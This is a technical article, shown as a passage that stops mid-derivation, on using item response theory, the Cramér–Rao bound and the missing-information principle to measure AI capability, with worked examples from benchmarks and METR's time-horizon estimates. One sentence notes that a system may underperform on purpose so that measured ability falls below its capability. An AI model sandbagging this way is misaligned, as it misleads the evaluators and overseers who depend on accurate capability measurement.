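# The Cramér–Rao bound and the missing-information principle in measuring AI capability

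## Measuring a hidden ability from task results

The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precise an unbiased estimate of an unknown quantity can be. The missing-information principle is a related identity that gives the precision lost when part of the relevant data is unseen. Both matter for testing artificial intelligence because evaluators cannot observe an AI system's capability directly. They give the system a finite number of tasks, record which ones it passes, and use a statistical response model to infer a hidden number that represents its capability. Most of these models come from item response theory (IRT), a branch of psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. IRT developed around educational and psychological tests in the middle of the twentieth century. In IRT, a task is called an "item."

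### The response matrix

The data form a table with one row for each system and one column for each task. A cell holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and is blank if nobody ran that system on that task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table a response matrix and catalogues examples from many benchmarks (published sets of tasks). The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, in which systems repair real faults in software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns. A row in this matrix usually represents a language model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and manages the attempts, so the results reflect both.

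The usual summary of a row is the percentage of tasks passed. That percentage depends on both the system and the tasks, and the row alone isn't enough to separate the two. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of competition programming problems, is an example. Its matrix is 88.8% full because older systems attempted 713 or 880 problems and newer ones attempted all 1,055. If the later problems are harder, a newer system can have a lower percentage than an older one and still be better at programming. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a medical system that scores 20% on one medical benchmark and 99% on another, and ask which result to trust.

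### Logistic response models

A response model gives each system and each task its own number. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic, or Rasch, response model. It assigns the system an ability $\theta$ and task $j$ a difficulty $b_j$, and the probability of a pass is

$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

When $\theta=b_j$ the probability of a pass is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of passing it. A system one unit above the difficulty passes with probability 0.73, and a system one unit below it with probability 0.27. The odds of a pass, $P_j/(1-P_j)$, equal $e^{\theta-b_j}$. If two systems attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds is $e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, this cancellation makes it possible to compare systems that took different tasks. The comparison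 works only if the evaluator has good values for the difficulties and the response model fits the data.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination $a_j$ for each task:

$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

Discrimination sets how steeply success rises around the difficulty. One unit above it, a system passes with probability 0.62 if $a_j=0.5$ and 0.88 if $a_j=2$. At a discrimination near zero, strong and weak systems pass about equally often, and the task hardly helps to tell them apart. (A three-parameter version also exists, with a floor for lucky guesses: about 0.25 on a question with four options.)

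Tasks for AI systems differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted response models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under two response models, ruled out a common value on all eight. However, the model that fits better does not always predict more reliably. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the one-parameter and two-parameter versions on two multilingual benchmarks, the mathematics problems of MGSM and the knowledge questions of MMLU. The two-parameter version fitted the data better. But for systems left out of the fit, its predictions of full-benchmark accuracy on MMLU were much too high, while the one-parameter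 version's errors stayed about the same.

As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, both versions also make the stronger assumption that the system with the higher $\theta$ has the higher probability of passing each task (given positive discriminations). Real systems depart from this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the same logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their fitted ability implied, and several of them did worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The accuracy of a single number depends on how varied the tasks are. Across the eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance between systems' abilities and that three explained 77%.

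### A test of 100 tasks

The calculations from here on use an example test of 100 tasks, twenty at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Every task has discrimination 1, and the evaluator knows all the difficulties and discriminations exactly.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Chance of a pass at ability 0 | Expected passes | Chance of a pass at ability 1 | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
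| −2 | 20 | 0.88 | 17.6 | 0.95 | 19.1 |
| −1 | 20 | 0.73 | 14.6 | 0.88 | 17.6 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.73 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.27 | 5.4 |
| All | 100 | | 50.0 | | 66.7 |

On the full test, the stronger system passes 67 tasks and the weaker one passes 50. If the weaker system takes only the forty easiest tasks and the stronger one only the forty hardest, the weaker system passes 81% of its tasks on average and the stronger one 38%. The weaker system now has the higher score, though neither system's ability has changed.

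### The origin and unit of the scale

The formulas contain ability and difficulty only as a difference, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the two-parameter version, multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing every discrimination by 10 also leaves them unchanged. Data therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale, and the analyst has to choose them.

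Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The research group Epoch AI applies their approach to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Another convention gives the systems used for calibration a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, as Zhuang and colleagues explain, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of those systems. In the 100-task test, the choice of discrimination 1 sets the unit and the middle group of tasks sets the zero.

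Since the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call one system twice as able as another. Differences and errors are meaningful, but only when the unit is stated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, charts capability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving tasks (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). For the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, CAISI (2026) described the unit as 200 points for a threefold increase, which is the same scale after rounding. With discrimination 1, one unit of $\theta$ multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72, and equals about 174 of these points, so an error of 0.1 in $\theta$ would appear as about 17 points.

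### Local independence and the likelihood

Combining results from many tasks in a response model requires one more assumption, local independence, which means that a system's results on different tasks are independent given its ability $\theta$. Results still correlate across a population of systems because stronger systems pass more tasks, but $\theta$ is assumed to account for all of that correlation. The assumption can fail when tasks share a reading passage or a prompt template.

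Under local independence the probability of a whole row is a product over tasks. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the system passed task $j$ and 0 if it failed. For $n$ tasks,

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P_j(\theta)^{x_j}\,[1-P_j(\theta)]^{1-x_j}.$$

This function is called the likelihood when the results are fixed and $\theta$ varies. Suppose a system attempts three tasks of discrimination 1, at difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and passes the two easier ones but fails the hardest. The likelihood is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27, at $\theta=0$, 0.32 at $\theta=1$, and 0.23 at $\theta=2$. It peaks at about $\theta=0.8$, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the system's ability.

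In general the peak is where the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, that is, where

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,[x_j-P_j(\theta)]=0.$$

For the 100-task test, solving this equation gives the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. A system with 60 passes gets an estimate of 0.59, whichever 60 tasks it passed. The percentage correct therefore keeps all the information the results contain about ability, provided that every system takes the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if discriminations differ, the total has to weight each pass by the discrimination of its task. A system that passes all 100 tasks has no finite estimate, because a higher $\theta$ always makes a perfect record more probable.

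### Estimators and their errors

An estimator, such as maximum likelihood, is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from results. Results vary by chance, so the guesses vary too. If a system of ability 0 took the 100 tasks many times, its number of passes would average 50, with a standard deviation of about 4. A run with 54 passes would give an estimate of 0.23, and a run with 46 would give −0.23. An evaluator can run nearly this experiment on a language model that keeps no memory between runs, whereas a human examinee would remember the questions.

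The bias of an estimator is the average of its estimates over such repetitions minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as $\theta$. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

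An estimator can have a small variance and still be bad. The rule "always answer 0" has zero variance but is useless for any system whose ability is not 0. Researchers commonly use less extreme rules that accept some bias to reduce variance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues multiply the likelihood by a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and take the peak of the product, which biases the estimate toward 0. On the 100-task test, this rule gives an estimate of 0.56 instead of 0.59 for 60 passes, and about 4 instead of infinity for a perfect record. The Cramér–Rao bound in its basic form applies to unbiased estimators. It derives their smallest possible variance from the Fisher information, a measure of how much the results reveal about $\theta$.

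### Ability and capability

All of these errors are distances from $\theta$, the parameter in the response model that accounts for a system's results on certain tasks under certain conditions. Capability is what the system can do when it tries, and it can differ from $\theta$ by far more than a standard error.

Test conditions are one source of the gap. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese system, it used the developer's prompt for the mathematics benchmarks; without that prompt, the results were 5–10% lower. CAISI also ran several American systems with some of their safeguards disabled so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. Question wording is another source. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) tested seven small open language models on reworded versions of the questions in eight sets of tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task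 set, accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from average accuracy on the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Jo and Wilson also prove that data from a single style of wording cannot separate the effect of the wording from the ability, because adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the distribution of results unchanged. Adding more questions in the same style reduces the standard error but not this gap.

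The response model can also fit the data well but measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark scraped from public sources, which may consistently rank systems by how much they have memorised. Many safety benchmarks count a refusal as a pass, so a high $\theta$ on them reflects caution more than skill. A system may also underperform on purpose, in which case the ability shown in its answers is below its capability.

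### Item-response methods in AI evaluation

The earliest AI applications that Zhuang and colleagues cite date from 2016. Much of the later interest came from the cost of running large benchmarks. tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) cut collections of benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their tasks, and Fluid Benchmarking (2025) chooses each task based on earlier answers. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a response model with several abilities per system. From a system's results on 16 questions, the model predicted the system's accuracy on 112 unseen question sets with an average error below 7 percentage points.

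By 2026 the methods had moved from research papers into routine reporting. CAISI uses them to compare American and Chinese systems. Epoch AI has rebuilt its index on a Bayesian response model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) justifies the change by saying that the new model's estimates of uncertainty are better founded. Anthropic (2026) mentions an internal version of Epoch's index in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The research institute Ai2 has a tool, BenchMIRT, that audits benchmarks question by question. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has published guidance on statistical models for evaluation, arguing that common reporting practice can conflate different notions of performance and misjudge uncertainty.

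Researchers still dispute whether methods made for human examinees work for AI systems. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from human test data. A human test typically has thousands of examinees, enough to calibrate each question well. By contrast, the data set of Krumdick and colleagues has only 65 systems and 109,564 questions, or nearly 1,700 questions per system.

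## The Cramér–Rao bound on an ability estimate

In the simplest case, the only unknown is the system's ability $\theta$, which is a fixed number. The evaluator knows the difficulty and discrimination of every task exactly, the two-parameter response model is correct, and local independence holds. All the error in the estimate comes from chance in the results. The statisticians Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao separately derived the limit on that error in the 1940s. In practice, the difficulties are estimates too, which adds error.

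### The score and the Fisher information

The derivation starts from the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ability. Task $j$ contributes $x_j\log P_j+(1-x_j)\log(1-P_j)$ to the log-likelihood. In the two-parameter response model the slope of $P_j$ is $a_jP_j(1-P_j)$, and after some cancellation the derivative of the task's contribution is $a_j(x_j-P_j)$. The score for the whole test is

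$$S(\theta)=\frac{d}{d\theta}\log L(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,[x_j-P_j(\theta)].$$

Passes raise the score and failures lower it, and surprising results change it most. With discrimination 1, if a system has a 95% chance of passing a task, a pass adds 0.05 and a failure subtracts 0.95. On the 100-task test, the score is the number of passes minus the number expected at $\theta$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the score is zero.

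At the system's true ability, the score averages zero over repetitions of the test, because each result $x_j$ averages $P_j$. Its variance there is the Fisher information:

$$I(\theta)=\operatorname{Var}[S(\theta)].$$

It may not be obvious why a variance should measure information. The connection is that the same quantity equals the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true ability, with the sign reversed:

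$$I(\theta)=-E\!\left[\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2}\log L(\theta)\right].$$

The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the narrower the range of abilities that fit the results almost as well as the estimate does. In the two-parameter response model, the curvature at any given $\theta$ is $-\sum a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$. This expression doesn't contain $x_j$, so its value is the same whichever tasks the system passes.

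### Deriving the bound

Write $p(x;\theta)$ for the probability of a complete row of results $x$ when the ability is $\theta$. Let $T(x)$ be an unbiased estimator, so that, for every $\theta$,

$$\sum_x T(x)\,p(x;\theta)=\theta.$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $\theta$. The right side becomes 1. On the left, the derivative of $p$ equals $S\,p$, because the score is the derivative of $\log p$. Hence

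$$\sum_x T(x)\,S(\theta)\,p(x;\theta)=E[T\,S]=1.$$

Since $S$ averages zero, $E[TS]$ is the covariance of $T$ and $S$, so that covariance is 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances. Therefore $1\le\operatorname{Var}(T)\,I(\theta)$, or

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)\ge\frac{1}{I(\theta)}.$$

The smallest possible standard error is $1/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. The argument doesn't depend on how the estimator works, so a better formula can't go below this limit.

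The proof requires four regularity conditions: the set of possible results is the same for every $\theta$, the probabilities are differentiable in $\theta$, the derivative of the sum equals the sum of the derivatives, and the information is positive and finite. A test with finitely many pass-or-fail tasks and logistic curves meets them all. The standard example of a failure is $n$ uniform random draws between 0 and an unknown limit $\theta$, where the range of possible data depends on $\theta$. The largest draw times $(n+1)/n$ is an unbiased estimator of $\theta$, and its variance is $\theta^2/[n(n+2)]$, which shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. If the conditions held, the variance could shrink no faster than $1/n$.

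The same steps work for any smooth function of ability. If $T$ is an unbiased estimator of $g(\theta)$, then $\operatorname{Var}(T)\ge g'(\theta)^2/I(\theta)$. This version applies when an evaluator reports ability in other units, such as expected accuracy or hours of human work.

Equality holds only if the estimator's error is a multiple of the score. The number of passes on the 100-task test meets this condition as an estimator of the expected number of passes, and its variance at ability 0 is 17.06, which equals the bound. For $\theta$ itself, equality would require the estimator $\theta+S(\theta)/I(\theta)$, which nobody can compute without knowing $\theta$.

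### Information from one task and from a whole test

The score of a single task is $a_j(x_j-P_j)$, and the variance of a pass-or-fail result is $P_j(1-P_j)$. The information from one task is therefore

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,[1-P_j(\theta)].$$

Under local independence the scores of different tasks are independent, so their variances add:

$$I(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,[1-P_j(\theta)].$$

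A task is most informative when the system has an even chance of passing it. With discrimination 1, a task supplies 0.25 units of information when its difficulty equals the ability, 0.20 when it is one unit away, 0.10 at two units, 0.018 at four and 0.0025 at six. One task at the right difficulty therefore supplies about as much information as a hundred tasks that are six units too easy.

A task with higher discrimination supplies more information about abilities near its difficulty but less about abilities far from it. At its own difficulty, a task with discrimination 2 supplies 1.0, four times as much as a task with discrimination 1. Two units away it supplies only 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the task with discrimination 1. Guessing also reduces information. If a weak system can guess the right option one time in four, a task with discrimination 1 supplies 0.15 at its difficulty instead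 of 0.25, because some of the passes are luck.

For the 100-task test, the totals are as follows.

| Ability | Expected passes | Information | Smallest standard error | Chance of a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 17.06 | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 12.29 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 96.1 | 3.54 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 0.56 |

On CAISI's scale, a standard error of 0.24 is about 42 points and one of 1.34 is about 232 points. Every row uses the same 100 tasks, so precision falls at high ability only because the tasks become too easy. When ability is far above the difficulty of the hardest task, each further unit of ability cuts the information by a factor of about 2.7.

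To bring the standard error at ability 6 back to 0.24, the evaluator would need about 3,045 tasks in the original mix. Adding 66 tasks of difficulty 6 to the original 100 would have the same effect, since each supplies 0.25 units of Fisher information at that ability. Adaptive tests therefore choose tasks near the current estimate of ability. Evaluators of frontier systems can do this only if someone has written enough tasks that hard.

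### Perfect records

The estimates for the last row are distributed nothing like a bell curve around the true ability with a standard deviation of 1.34. A system of ability 6 has a 0.56 chance of passing all 100 tasks, and a perfect record has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The system has a 0.32 chance of failing exactly one task, which gives an estimate of 5.42. Two failures give 4.71 and more failures give lower estimates still, so no possible record gives an estimate near 6.

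No estimator of $\theta$ is unbiased at every ability. A test of 100 tasks has finitely many possible rows of results, so an estimator with finite values has a largest value, and its average can't exceed that. Ability has no upper limit, so the estimator is biased for any system whose ability is above that value. No estimator is unbiased over an interval of abilities either. The average estimate is an analytic function of $\theta$, meaning that its values on any interval determine its values everywhere, so an estimator that was unbiased on an interval would be unbiased everywhere.

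The bound for unbiased estimators of $\theta$ therefore applies to estimators that do not exist on a finite test, but it remains useful as an approximation. When the information is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate is close to normally distributed around the true ability, with a variance close to $1/I(\theta)$. On the 100-task test at ability 0, its standard deviation is 0.243 and the bound is 0.242. The standard deviation excludes perfect and empty records, which have a combined probability below one in $10^{39}$ at that ability. At ability 6 the approximation breaks down because the expected number of failures is 0.57, and nearly everything the evaluator learns comes from failures.

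A perfect record still sets a lower limit on a system's ability, but no upper limit. At ability 4.3, a system has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tasks, and the chance is smaller at lower abilities. An evaluator who sees a perfect record can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ability is at least 4.3. Reporting this lower limit is more honest than reporting an estimate with a symmetric error bar, which would imply an upper limit too.

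### Biased estimators

Since some bias is unavoidable, the more general form of the bound is often the relevant one. Let $b(\theta)$ be the bias. The average estimate is $\theta+b(\theta)$, and its derivative is $1+b'(\theta)$. Putting this in place of 1 in the derivation gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)\ge\frac{[1+b'(\theta)]^2}{I(\theta)},$$

and the mean squared error is at least this amount plus $b(\theta)^2$. The rule "always answer 0" has bias $-\theta$, whose derivative is −1, so its variance can be zero. The bound correctly permits it.

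Shrinkage is the useful middle case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, weight the likelihood by a standard normal curve, which pulls the estimate toward 0. For a system near ability 0 on the 100-task test, this multiplies the estimate by about $17.06/18.06$, or 0.945. The derivative of the bias is then about −0.055, and the smallest possible standard error falls from 0.242 to 0.229. The bias grows with distance from 0, but for abilities within about 1.4 units of 0, the squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance, so shrinkage gives a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood.

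At ability 6, the same rule's estimates would average 3.86 over repetitions, which is more than 2 units too low. Even a perfect record gives only 3.97, the highest estimate the rule can produce on this test. The estimates would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the rule looks almost ten times as precise as the 1.34 in the table. A small standard error on a strong system may therefore mean only that the estimate barely changes with the results. A reader also needs to know the bias, or at least how much the estimator shrinks.

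### The van Trees bound

The bound for biased estimators depends on the bias function, which differs from one estimator to the next. An alternative is to average the error over a population of systems. Suppose abilities in the population follow a density $\pi(\theta)$, a prior. The van Trees inequality, which the engineer Harry Van Trees published in 1968, bounds the mean squared error averaged over both the population and the results:

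$$E[(T-\theta)^2]\ge\frac{1}{E_\pi[I(\theta)]+I_\pi},\qquad I_\pi=\int\frac{\pi'(\theta)^2}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The denominator contains the test's average information and the prior's information, $I_\pi$. For a normal prior with standard deviation $\sigma$, $I_\pi=1/\sigma^2$.

The proof follows the earlier one with the joint density $p(x;\theta)\pi(\theta)$ in place of the likelihood. The derivative of its logarithm is $S(\theta)+\pi'(\theta)/\pi(\theta)$. Integration by parts shows that the average product of this derivative and the error $T-\theta$ is 1 if the prior density falls to zero at both ends of its range. The two terms of the derivative are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the result. The proof does not require the estimator to be unbiased, so the inequality covers every estimator, including shrinkage estimators.

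With a standard normal prior, the average information from the 100-task test is about 16, and the prior adds 1. The root mean squared error over the population is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24. This is close to the Cramér–Rao value at ability 0, because most of the population has abilities that the test measures well. Only about one system in a billion has an ability above 6, so the error on such a system has almost no effect on the average.

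Evaluators most want to measure frontier systems, which are not typical draws from the population used for calibration. Suppose instead that the prior is a normal curve centred on 6 with standard deviation 1. The average information from the test is then about 0.86 and the prior adds 1, so the root mean squared error is at least 0.73. That bound is lower than 1.34, but more than half of the information in its denominator comes from what the evaluator assumed before running any task.

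### METR's time horizons

The time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR uses to measure the capability of frontier AI systems, has this problem at the top of its range. Human experts attempt the same tasks as the systems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time they need is used as the measure of each task's difficulty. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method as an application of item-response theory in which an external quantity, human time, supplies the units.

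For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is a slope. This is the two-parameter response model with ability $\log h$ and difficulty $\log t$, except that the slope belongs to the system and not to the task. The fit also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

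The information formula gives the number of results such a measurement needs. In METR's corrected fit, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a slope of about 0.6, so a result on a task at the horizon supplies at most $0.6^2/4$, or 0.09, units of information about $\log h$. An interval reaching a factor of two in each direction would require information of about 8, or roughly 90 independent results from 12-hour tasks. This assumes that the evaluator already knows the slope. METR's suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and repeating a task adds less information than running a new one.

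METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The estimates below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
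| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. If both intervals came from normal distributions for the logarithm of the horizon, the change would correspond to almost three times as much information, although the suite grew by only 34%. The comparison is rough because METR also revised or removed some older tasks and changed its testing software. Still, the change is roughly what the formula implies when many of the new tasks lie near the system's ability. GPT-5's upper limit instead rose from 2.0 to 2.2 times the estimate, perhaps because the estimate had moved closer to the end of the suite.

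The gain lasted only until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to a nearly saturated suite. The lower limit is less than half the estimate and the upper limit more than five times it. As with a perfect record, but to a lesser degree, the results rule out low abilities much better than high ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

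### Bootstrap intervals

METR computes these intervals using a hierarchical bootstrap rather than the Cramér–Rao bound. The bootstrap resamples the data to imitate repeating the whole study. For each system, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each resampled data set, and the spread of the fitted horizons gives the interval.

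The bound in this section treats the tasks as fixed and concerns only how much an estimate varies through chance in the results. METR's bootstrap also includes variation from the choice of tasks. METR says its intervals reflect what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and warns that they overstate the variation between runs on the same set. The bootstrap interval should therefore normally be wider than one based on the bound, and the extra width is appropriate if the aim is to measure skill at software work in general.

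However, the bootstrap can't supply information that the suite lacks. Each resample contains only tasks from the original suite, none of which was longer than 30 hours. Some resamples omit most of the long tasks that a strong system failed. With few of those failures left to lower the fitted curve, the estimated horizon can be well beyond the longest task. This is one reason the upper limits are so large. The exact value of such a limit depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape where there is no data.

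### The unknown slope

METR estimates a slope as well as a horizon for each system, which can reduce precision. With two unknowns, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the bound on the variance of each estimate is the matching diagonal entry of the inverse. If the tasks lie evenly on both sides of the system's ability, estimating the slope does not raise the bound for ability. If all the tasks are too easy, a steep curve with a lower ability and a shallow curve with a higher one can fit the results almost equally well.

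Suppose the evaluator in the 100-task test knows all the difficulties but has to estimate one slope for the system along with its ability, and the true slope is 1. Having to estimate the slope leaves the smallest possible standard error at 0.24 at ability 0, but raises it from 0.53 to 1.62 at ability 4 and from 1.34 to about 7 at ability 6.

METR found in its own data that better results can lower the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all the model's results on those tasks to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had forced the logistic curve to be shallow, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length than the steeper curve fitted without them. This can't happen in a response model with a fixed, positive slope, where an additional pass always raises the ability estimate.

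Giving all systems one common slope avoids the problem but adds an assumption. It lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to a little over 8 hours. METR compared about a dozen curve-fitting methods by testing each on task families left out of the fit, and the common slope predicted best on both measures. METR attributes this to the noise from estimating a separate slope for every system, which outweighs the benefit.

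An error in METR's code caused harmful shrinkage. Until March 2026, the code penalized large slopes, which made all the curves somewhat too shallow. Although the penalty applied only to the slope, it also biased the 50% horizon, in a direction that depended on where the tasks lay. It tended to lower the horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

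### Sensitivity to modelling choices

METR also tried other reasonable changes, including different curve shapes, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. Estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut its horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which the system did very well. METR found no sign that the system had memorised them, and took the drop to illustrate how much a few tasks can matter. For most other systems, the estimates with and without the public tasks agreed to within 5–10%.

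These alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals, which METR considers wide enough to cover its main source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. But the intervals treat the human completion times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026).

METR also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and refitted the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. For some systems with horizons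 of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Those intervals could not account for this difference, because every bootstrap refit used the same straight line.

Converting ability into human time means inverting the curve that relates difficulty to human time. By the rule for functions of ability, the standard error of the log horizon is therefore roughly the standard error of ability divided by the slope of the curve. Where difficulty barely changes with time, the slope is near zero, so a small error in ability becomes a large error in the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities themselves when the conversion is in doubt. After rescaling, the abilities from their response model were almost identical to METR's published estimates.

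### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier systems can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

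A working week is about 40 hours. The longest tasks in the older suite took 30 hours, and METR had already declared the suite's measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the intervals quoted above for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do not indicate how precise the new figure is. The longer tasks can again bring difficulties close to the ability of the strongest systems, where each result supplies the most information. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a suite well matched to the strongest systems now will soon be too easy.

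Some of the open-ended tasks have the opposite problem. Newsroom America reports that one of them required systems to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Like a task that every system passes, a task that every system fails limits the ability estimate from only one side, in this case from above, and gives almost no help in ranking the systems that attempted it.

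## The missing-information principle

The Fisher information, and therefore the Cramér–Rao bound, depends on which data the evaluator has. A list of passes and failures omits how close a system came to failing the tasks it passed, and how it would have done on tasks it wasn't given. Similarly, an analyst estimating a task's difficulty can't observe the true abilities of the systems that attempted it. Under the missing-information principle, the information in the observed data equals the information in the complete data minus the missing information, which measures the precision lost in each of these cases.

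### A problem about blood groups

*A Missing Information Principle* (Orchard and Woodbury, 1972) traces the idea to a 1946 conversation between Woodbury and C. W. Cotterman, who wanted to estimate how common the gene variants behind the ABO blood groups are. Everyone carries two copies of the gene, each of variant A, B or O. A researcher who knew everyone's pair could count the copies of each variant. But a blood test shows only the blood type, and a person with type A blood may carry either AA or AO.

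Ruth (2024), in *A review of Monte Carlo-based versions of the EM algorithm*, analyzes the blood types of 34 people from one district of Japan: 16 had type A, 7 type B, 10 type O and 1 type AB. The maximum likelihood estimates are 0.299 for the frequency of gene variant A and 0.128 for variant B, with standard errors of 0.062 and 0.042. If the researcher knew all 68 gene copies and they showed the same frequencies, the standard errors would be 0.056 and 0.041. The difference comes from the 23 people with type A or type B blood, any of whom may carry an unobserved O variant.

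### Deriving the principle

Let $x$ be the observed data, $z$ the unseen data and $\psi$ the parameter to estimate, which may be an ability, a difficulty or the mean of a population. The probability of the complete data is the probability of $x$ times the probability of $z$ given $x$, so the log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,z;\psi)=\log p(x;\psi)+\log p(z\mid x;\psi).$$

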